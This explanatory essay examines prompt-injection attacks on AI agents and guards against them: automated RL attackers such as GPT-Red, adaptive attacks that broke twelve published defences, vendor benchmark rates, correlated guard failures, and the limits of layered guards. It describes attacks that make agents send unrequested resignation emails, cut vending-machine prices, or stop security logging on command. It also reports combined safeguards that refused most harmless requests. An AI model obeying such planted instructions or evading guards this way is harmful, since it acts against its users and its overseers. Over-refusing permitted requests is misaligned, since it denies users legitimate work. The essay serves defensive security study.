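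OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for the company's browser, which was then two months old. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. The loop works like this:

1. The attacking model has a goal, such as getting the browser agent to send an email that the user never requested.
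2. It drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator.
3. The simulator works out what the agent would do if it came across this text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection and tries again, usually several times, before it settles on a final version.
5. Training rewards successful attacks, so the attacking model becomes better at finding them.
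6. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the injections that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitors and other safeguards.

OpenAI then repeats the process on the new version. It can also include outsiders' attacks by imitating methods it observes in real use.

Access to the target agent's reasoning makes the search for attacks much more efficient. It might show why an attack failed, such as which sentence led the agent to treat the text as suspicious. Without it, an attacker has to guess. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders this reasoning, and expects the advantage to help it find attacks before they do.

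OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train its automated attacker partly because serious attacks take many steps and their success is clear only at the end. Most earlier automated tests had looked for simple failures, such as a single unwanted tool call. The new attacker could lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

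In OpenAI's main example, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to send a letter of resignation to the company's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation instead of writing the reply. This happened in a test, and OpenAI used the attack to strengthen Atlas. It had given all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent before it published the example.

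OpenAI doesn't present the loop as a cure for prompt injection, which it says is, like scams aimed at people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it wants to make attacks harder and more expensive. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that engineers can't solve the problem once and move on.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who thinks that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen is right that the loop doesn't add the missing boundary between instructions and data. But "obvious failures" seems too dismissive if the attacker found strategies that experienced testers had missed. The only evidence that it did is OpenAI's own account.

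### GPT-Red and the other vendors' attackers

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacking model of the same name, which the company trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a real failure. A defending model earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its original task, so it earns nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

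OpenAI used about as much computing for this as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training on text. It then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections. The resulting model almost never failed against GPT-Red's direct injections. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks arriving through tools and outside content, the main danger for consumer assistants, succeeded more often.

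GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used the finished attack on the machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order. An outside attacker who could build a good enough copy of a system might work in the same way. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that criminals can't use it.

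Vendors have disagreed about whether automated systems are better than people at finding attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI later reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. Automated attackers may have improved in the meantime, but the two companies were also describing different tasks. OpenAI's test used prewritten scenarios and goals, which favours persistence, while Anthropic was referring to inventing new kinds of attack. An early version of GPT-Red did discover one new kind, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". OpenAI still uses human testers.

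Google tests Chrome's agent with malicious websites that it generates in an isolated environment. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models produce variations. The tests prioritize attacks through channels where strangers can reach many users, such as social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as unwanted payments or stolen passwords. Google measures how often attacks succeed after engineering changes to see whether they made the agent easier to attack. It also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious flaws.

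An automated attacker searches only within the scenarios its developers define. In OpenAI's training, each scenario specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as success. A scenario that lets the attacker change only a page's content would not reveal BragJack, in which a browser extension gave commands through the user's own channel. A vendor has to think of attacks through extensions first, or find the flaw by other means, such as AI tools that search ordinary program code for bugs.

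## How well do AI guards hold against attackers who adapt?

Developers often test a guard on a collection of known attacks and count how many get through. A result near zero says little about security, because an attacker who fails can reword the text and try again. A better test uses adaptive attacks, which somebody designs and tunes against the particular defence they face. The two tests measure different things:

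```
fixed list:       successful attacks / attacks on the list
adaptive attack:  success rate of the best attack anyone can find against this defence
```

A guard can do well on the first measure just by recognising the attacks on its list. These attacks worked against some earlier model, and developers may have trained the guard on the same collection or a similar one. An attacker needs only one text that the guard doesn't recognise.

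Some of the standard lists of test attacks are also very easy to defend against. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a simple guard that uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns before the agent receives it. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, the guard cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o from 58 per cent to zero.

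The team concluded that the benchmarks needed improving, mainly because their attacks were weak. They also contained programming errors and scored results poorly. One benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent called a certain tool, even if the tool did nothing harmful. The guard also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 83 to 74 per cent. An older detector reduced it to 41 per cent.

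### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The 14 researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They borrowed their approach from image recognition, where researchers repeatedly published defences against doctored pictures and others then broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. They also followed a rule of cryptography from 1883, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works.

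All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, selects the best and uses them to improve the next round. The team did this in four ways:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internal values which changes in wording are likely to help. They need full access to the model, and the team considers them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, as OpenAI later did for Atlas.
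- Search keeps a pool of attack texts and has a language model produce variations on the better ones.
- People write attacks by hand. The team held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten to stop prompt injections.

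| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
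| Secret test the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Most of these defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. In the team's own test, Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text, let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, the share that got through rose from 2 per cent with standard attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones.

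Of the 12 defenses, the detectors are the most similar to the classifiers that vendors use, and one of them, Model Armor, is a Google product. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked harmless and contained no obvious attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could flag such texts only by also flagging many more legitimate ones. This is the same threshold problem, but the attacker now looks for texts that score just below the threshold.

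Human contestants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 69 against MELON and 123 against the detectors in their strictest setting. On a subset of scenarios and defences, they succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. A scenario counted as broken if just one of the hundreds of contestants succeeded, so this doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the search program. In a later comparison by OpenAI, GPT-Red did far better than human testers, which suggests that the human advantage may not have lasted.

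### How far the 2025 results reach

The team wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't measure how expensive the attacks would be. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure. That is a reasonable standard for a bank, but it is little help in estimating how many criminals would bother to attack an ordinary person's mailbox.

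The search program also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant normally gets no such feedback. But this advantage can't explain all the results, because the contestants succeeded with limited information, and MELON failed in most cases even when the attacker didn't know its design.

The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team didn't test them all on the same benchmarks or with the same attacks. Even the same defence can score very differently on the same benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Spotlighting let through 42 per cent of standard AgentDojo attacks on a GPT-4o agent, compared with 1 per cent in the other study.

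The team mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas vendors combine several. The team reports that its attacks still worked against combined detectors. None of the 12 defences was an action critic like Chrome's, which never receives the hostile page, so the results are less relevant to that design.

Training may still help despite these results. In image recognition, the training that gave meaningful protection kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model. The three training defences in the study used attacks that were too weak or were prepared in advance. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is closer to the successful image-recognition training, though Nasr and colleagues caution that such protection covers only the range of attacks used in training.

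### What the 2026 measurements show

Vendors now publish more detailed results, often from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. One of its benchmarks consists of 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests in early 2026. They cover coding, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. The attackers' goals include stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. The benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds, averaged across the goals.

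OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives results for Astra and its predecessor. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's comparison from July:

| Model | Published by | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
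| Muse Spark | Anthropic | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anthropic | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got different results in the two companies' tests, so the tests can't have been identical. If Astra's improvement over Sol were the same in Anthropic's version, Astra would score about 6 per cent there, still roughly three times the rate for Opus 5. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't say this about Sol, so part of the improvement may come from the safeguards.

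These tests are harder than the older benchmarks because contestants wrote the attacks to succeed against recent agents. But when a newer model is tested, the list of attacks is fixed, as it was in those benchmarks. Astra came out months after the contests, so the contestants almost certainly didn't tune their attacks to it. An attacker who spent a week on Astra alone would probably do better than 8.5 per cent.

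OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red to generate the attacks. Without the production safeguards that might catch some of them, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic. For Astra, OpenAI reports 0.21 per cent, about one-eighteenth of that rate, but it also used its GPT-Red method to train Astra. For jailbreaks, OpenAI checked whether the training had generalised by taking half the test prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe a similar check for injections.

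The two tests also rank OpenAI's models differently. In the internal test, Sol was slightly easier to attack than the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, but on the Gray Swan benchmark it was the most resistant of the three. Anyone who chooses among them based on one test may pick the wrong model for their product.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production. If it also used the same version of the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts should be about 2 per cent or lower. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the model is more resistant than Opus 5. Resistance to outside attackers doesn't guarantee resistance to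 misuse by users. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests least often.

Companies may prefer cheaper models for routine tasks such as summarising email, so the security of these models matters too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, most of them run without production safeguards. In coding and computer use, Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attackers about as well as Anthropic's best models. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen.

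Anthropic's best result comes from the browser, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios with the product's safeguards on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what users meet, the true success rate could still be about 2 per cent. Real attackers can also look for situations that the test didn't cover.

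### Have success rates fallen?

Attack success rates have fallen within each vendor's line of models, but unevenly. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell by nearly two-thirds between versions 4.8 and 5. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest improvement in its agent safety tests was in injection resistance. The rate for OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell sharply with Astra.

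Comparing models over longer periods is difficult because both the tests and the attackers keep changing. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them, which leaves no common scale with earlier models. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. A few months later, according to another VentureBeat article, an adaptive attacking tool made by Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts on the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding environment. The newer model may have been easier to attack, the tool may have been stronger, or the environments may have differed.

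Fewer measurements come from researchers independent of the vendors. Gray Swan is a separate company, but the vendors publish these results in their own documents. Attacks on finished products, such as the BioShocking tests of six AI browsers and the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, show that outsiders were still getting past guards in 2026. But these attacks don't give a success rate comparable to the vendors' figures.

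### Why a small rate can still be a large risk

A short formula gives the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 1%, n = 100:   1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366 = about 63%
```

A success rate of 1 per cent per attempt gives an attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. At 0.2 per cent, the rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt, the attacker needs 347. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1 per cent rate against an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk and an unsolved problem. The arithmetic supports that, at least for attackers who can easily keep trying.

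Independence means that the result of one attempt tells the attacker nothing about the next. Real attempts are rarely like that, as results for an older model show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
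| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success over 100, most likely because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If the chance per attempt is 2 per cent in half of all situations and zero in the other half, the average is still 1 per cent. But after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in about 87 per cent of the first half and none of the second, which is 43 per cent overall instead of the 63 per cent the formula predicts. Repeating almost the same text has a similar effect, since a model that resists it once will usually resist it again.

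Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure, as the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* did, may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and the formula then underestimates the risk. It shows why single-attempt rates are misleading, but a vendor that wants to know the risk after 100 attempts has to test 100 attempts.

AI guards are also less reliable when an attacker can keep trying. According to VentureBeat, when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

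Limiting the number of attempts can therefore protect against attacks as much as improving the model. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker whom the vendor blocks after five attempts has only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. Blocking also denies the attacker the feedback needed to improve the text.

This works best when the attacker needs an account, as in Meta's support chat. It is harder with indirect injections, because the vendor has to recognise the failed attempts and connect them to one source. An attacker can send emails from many addresses or plant text on many sites. If the attacker has practised in private, the victim's provider may receive only the finished attack.

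### What imperfect guards are good for

Defenders argue that guards don't have to stop every attacker to be worth having. Much of the hostile text on the open web is crude, and a classifier that catches only familiar phrases will stop a good deal of it. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and call them a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

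Anthropic's tests of its browser extension in November 2025 show how much better safeguards can add. Its automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports the share of individual attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
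| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards made only a modest difference, and almost none for two of the four models. The improved safeguards cut attack success rates by about 80 per cent or more. The oldest model with the improved safeguards was harder to attack than the newest model without them. The figures count individual attacks, so they don't show how many environments had at least one successful attack in 100 attempts. An attacker who tuned texts specifically against the improved safeguards might also have done better than one who combined known techniques.

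Even so, a fall from 13.8 to 2.0 per cent means that an attacker needs about seven times as many attempts for each success. That may make ordinary phishing more attractive to someone who sends the same hidden text to thousands of strangers. But an attacker targeting one company's finance director can have a program make a few hundred more attempts, which may cost very little compared with what the mailbox is worth.

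An expert may need weeks to write text that gets past a guard, but anyone can then copy it. If the expert sells it, as criminals already do with other hacking tools, unskilled attackers can use it until the guard's vendor finds a sample and updates the guard.

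## Does guarding one model with another solve the problem or move it?

AI guards stop many attacks and miss some. Their critics object to more than the misses, and doubt that a vendor gains much by having one model watch another with the same weakness. This objection usually runs together four claims:

1. Every guard needs a guard of its own, so the chain never ends.
2. An attacker can inject a guard that reads hostile text.
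3. The guard and the model behind it miss the same attacks.
4. The product comes to depend on a guard that somebody has to retrain for ever.

A vendor can address one of these problems and still face the others. For example, keeping hostile text away from a guard model makes the guard hard to attack with prompt injection, but doesn't ensure that it catches what the main model misses.

### The argument against more AI

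Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, made the best-known version of the objection about ten weeks before ChatGPT came out. Developers had proposed using a model to check the incoming text or the output, or wording their instructions more cleverly. He granted that it is easy to think of an example where each idea works, but said it is often just as easy to think of an attack that defeats it. His favourite attack, by Marco Bueno, is a single text that orders the main model to print "LOL", then asks the injection detector to report that no injection took place.

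He had other reasons too. Filters block legitimate content, as web forums found in the 2000s when they removed everything that looked like an HTML tag, which made it impossible to discuss HTML. An injection filter would likewise stop a translation program from translating an article about injections. Attackers look for whatever gap remains, so a defence that works 99 per cent of the time isn't good enough. The fix for SQL injection is known and certain to work, but a developer who patches a hole with more AI can't know whether the patch is reliable, because nobody fully understands what the model will do.

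Willison said the only approach he would trust was an interface that takes instructions and untrusted text separately and treats them independently. In May 2023 he was still arguing that more AI would not solve the problem, and joked that nothing in computer science was harder than persuading AI enthusiasts of this. In 2024 he added that system prompts, the separate field that most vendors now offer for the developer's instructions, had not proved fully reliable.

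The essay's argument about guarantees has held up, since the adaptive attacks of 2025 got past every kind of guard he had in mind. But the essay is less absolute than its title. He accepts that a defence that works 95 per cent of the time may be enough for some applications, that a person could approve the dangerous actions, and that a user who types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer has hardly been harmed. A developer can therefore accept most of the essay and still install a guard to reduce the number of successful attacks, as long as they don't claim that it stops them all.

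### What a guard has in its favour

A guard has a much narrower job than the assistant it protects. The assistant has to follow many kinds of instructions and call tools, while many guards only return a score or a verdict. An attacker who takes over such a guard can make it give the wrong answer but can't make it send an email. The attacker still has to make the main model do the damage, so the text has to work on both models. Bueno's text was an attempt at this, and it was short because the guards of 2022 were easy to fool.

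Vendors can also limit how much of an attacker's text the guard sees. All the guards in the 2022 essay read either the attacker's words or the output they led to. Chrome's action critic and Claude Code's classifier receive instructions aimed at them only if the main model copies those instructions into the action it proposes. The claim that attackers can inject the guard therefore holds for guards that read everything, but is much weaker for these designs. Restricting what the guard reads also leaves it with less information about the task.

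The last argument for a guard is that even an imperfect one makes attacks more expensive, though this deters mass mailings more than an attack on one valuable mailbox.

Companies that sell guards argue on both sides. Alan Zabihi, who runs Superagent, a company that sells guard models, replies to the 2022 essay in *Three years later* (Zabihi, 2025). He concedes that the essay was mostly right at the time, when guards were either crude classifiers or general-purpose models asked to act as filters. He says that companies can now train small models for defence alone, retrain them as new attacks appear and adapt them to each customer's traffic. He admits that these models will never be 100 per cent secure, but says that ordinary software isn't either. This is true, but it doesn't answer the comparison with SQL injection, which engineers can fix for certain. He also offers no measurements to support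 his claim that the remaining gap is small enough. If a guard learns what is normal from a customer's traffic, an attacker who can add to that traffic might teach it to treat some attacks as normal.

Lakera, which belongs to the security company Check Point, takes nearly the opposite view in an undated post. It argues that a language model used as a judge is open to the same attacks as the model it judges, and often fails without anyone noticing. It recommends classifiers that don't follow instructions, which it also sells. Bueno's request to the detector would indeed have no effect on a program that only calculates a score. But an attacker can still get past a classifier with wording that scores low, and in the adaptive tests such wording got past all four of the separate detectors most of the time. Lakera calls its classifiers deterministic because the same input always produces the same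 result. That makes them easier to test, but an attacker can still change the result by changing the input.

A model that guards itself is in the worst position. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it must follow its security instructions while processing text written to override them. Attackers got around a ban on revealing a secret by having the model use the secret instead, or by observing which questions it refused. The second method would also defeat a separate guard that only searched the output for the secret, because the secret never appears there. A guard with such a narrow job is harder for attackers to take over, but it can miss more attacks.

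### Must every guard have a guard?

A system can be more reliable than its parts, as mathematicians have known since the 1950s. The claim that the chain never ends assumes that it can't. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) considers circuits whose components each have some constant probability of failing and giving the wrong output (Gács, 1986). According to Leverentz and Thomas's (2018) slides on von Neumann's lectures, designers can drive the probability of error towards zero with enough redundancy, even though they can't trust any single component.

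A majority vote gives the idea in its simplest form. Suppose three components each give the wrong output 10 per cent of the time, and the circuit uses the answer that at least two of them give:

```
two wrong:     3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%
three wrong:   0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1     = 0.1%
wrong result:                        2.8%
```

This leaves out the component that counts the votes, which can also fail. Von Neumann's designs allow for that by duplicating this component too. A chain of fallible guards can therefore be useful without a perfect guard at the end, so the objection that every guard needs another guard is weak on its own.

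When several guards protect an AI model, any one of them can usually block a message, so each added guard can stop attacks the others miss but can also block harmless messages. If two guards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent (a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely), both will miss only 1 per cent. A third such guard would cut that to 0.1 per cent. But the misses are probably not independent, because every guard checks the same text, and the attacker chose that text because it was hard to catch.

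### When two guards miss the same attacks

A formula gives the joint miss rate for any degree of dependence. Call the two guards' miss rates *a* and *b*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same attacks:

```
both miss = ab + r × √( a(1 − a) × b(1 − b) )

a = b = 10%:   both miss = 1% + r × 9%
```

The formula is only the definition of correlation rearranged, so it always holds for two guards that check the same texts. The effect of *r* is large:

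| Correlation | Attacks both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

If the two guards' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the second guard stops nearly half of the attacks that get past the first, so it may well be worth its cost. But a vendor that assumed the guards fail independently would expect 1 per cent of attacks to get past both, when more than five times as many would.

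The correlation also depends on the attacks. Two guards might fail independently on crude spam but almost always together on carefully written business emails. The correlation can't reach 1 if the guards have different miss rates. If one misses 10 per cent of attacks and the other 1 per cent, at most 1 per cent can get past both, which limits *r* to about 0.3. A low correlation may therefore mean only that one guard is much better than the other.

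### Twenty-seven programs and one missile

Engineers faced the same question when they tried to make software reliable through duplication. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides between their outputs. This could make software much more reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared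 their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. The paper's test statistic implies that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. In two of those cases, eight versions failed.

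Copying doesn't explain this, since all the common faults that the researchers first identified involved versions from both universities. The programmers seem to have made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, which should be zero or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

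The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some of them of misstating it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that duplication may help less than it would if the versions failed independently, and they suggested that a project could make up for this with more versions.

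Writing several versions of the same program used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Adding a second or third AI guard costs little for similar reasons, but finding out whether it fails on different attacks from the others takes much more work.

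### Do language models share their mistakes?

Models from different companies share more mistakes than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models on multiple-choice exam questions. On one of the two question sets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

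Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company's family. A vendor sets up this kind of pairing when it uses its best model to check the output of a cheaper one from the same family.

The overlap is even larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The correlations were about the same after excluding questions that may have been in the models' training data.

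None of these tests involved an attacker, so putting 0.77 into the formula would not show that two guards are nearly as bad as one. Two models can share a misconception about world politics and still respond differently to a hidden instruction. But the results do mean that vendors should prove the models' failures are independent instead of assuming it.

### A measurement on real guards

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much guards overlap under attack, which they say nobody had done for any pair. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older model with weak protections of its own. One was a guard model, and the others included filters for odd-looking text and probes of Vicuna's internal activity. An attacking program then used jailbreaks, not prompt injections, to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, tuning its wording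 against each safeguard separately.

Without any safeguard, the attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time. The guard model cut this to 3 per cent. The best of the other six safeguards reduced it only to 65 per cent, and the remaining five made no clear difference.

Between pairs of these six weaker safeguards, the correlation in which requests got through ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguard, pairs of runs correlated about as strongly, at 0.62 on average, so the correlation between safeguards is not strong evidence of shared blind spots. Some requests were easier to get past the model than others, whichever safeguard was used. This resembles the missile experiment, where the difficulty of the task may have mattered more than any similarity between the programmers. If the difficulty of the requests matters more here too, buying the second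 guard from a different company will remove only part of the correlation.

The researchers then attacked the safeguards in combination:

| Combination | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted from separate tests | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |

Six weak safeguards together worked better than the best of them alone, but the improvement was less than half of what separate tests had predicted. In each of the four pairs tested, the second safeguard added no detectable protection. Nearly all the protection came from the guard model, which was less reliable than the 3 per cent figure suggests, because a different attack method got past it 19 per cent of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

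Combining the safeguards also made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Of 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused eight, and the model with all seven safeguards refused 83. It refused 23 of those only when safeguards were combined. Tests on a model this old can't predict how Copilot or Gemini would behave, but they are a good reason to distrust any protection rate that a vendor has calculated by multiplying the rates for individual safeguards.

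A design that forces the guards to differ gave a more encouraging result. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) had a panel of models vote on changes that an AI agent wanted to make to a company's cloud systems. The models came from different families and had different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some could veto a change. A single checking model approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3 per cent and added a few seconds' delay. He and Yu were testing their own system, and they left ambiguous cases out of these figures. They also assume that models from one family are likely to fail together, perhaps completely, unless there is evidence otherwise, which seems a sensible default for others too. The panel still reads the agent's proposal and the evidence for it, and He and Yu list instructions hidden in that material among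 the threats.

### The guard as a way in

Antivirus software is the closest precedent for a guard that is itself open to attack. A virus scanner has to open files that criminals have written, and it usually has the privileges to inspect and delete anything on the computer. A bug in the scanner can therefore be worse than a bug in the programs it protects. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, reported flaws in Symantec's products that an attacker could exploit just by emailing someone a file, because the scanner opened it without waiting for the user. Security software can also cause damage without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which makes a related kind of security software, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in one of the largest computer failures on record.

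Antivirus software was still worth having for most people. It stopped large amounts of known malware that users might otherwise have opened, and flaws in the scanners were rare by comparison. Engineers also learned to give scanners less power. In 2018 Microsoft let its Defender scanner run in a sandbox, so a file that took over the scanner would not immediately control the computer.

AI guards can follow the same path, and one that only answers yes or no already has very little power to abuse. But AI guards are harder to repair. Symantec could correct the faulty code, and the same file would never work again. The vendor of an AI guard can train it to reject a particular text, but can't be sure it will reject a paraphrase.

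An anecdote from October 2026 describes an AI guard with too much power. Clubic, a French technology site, heard it from Adrien Merveille, Check Point's technical director for France, at a security conference in Monaco. According to Merveille, a company had AI agents check its security logs, the records of every connection, for signs of an attack. Attackers hid an instruction in a part of a web request where the sender can write freely. It said to stop logging anything from a certain address for the next ten minutes. An agent followed the instruction. When the attackers had finished, they used another hidden message to tell it to resume normal logging.

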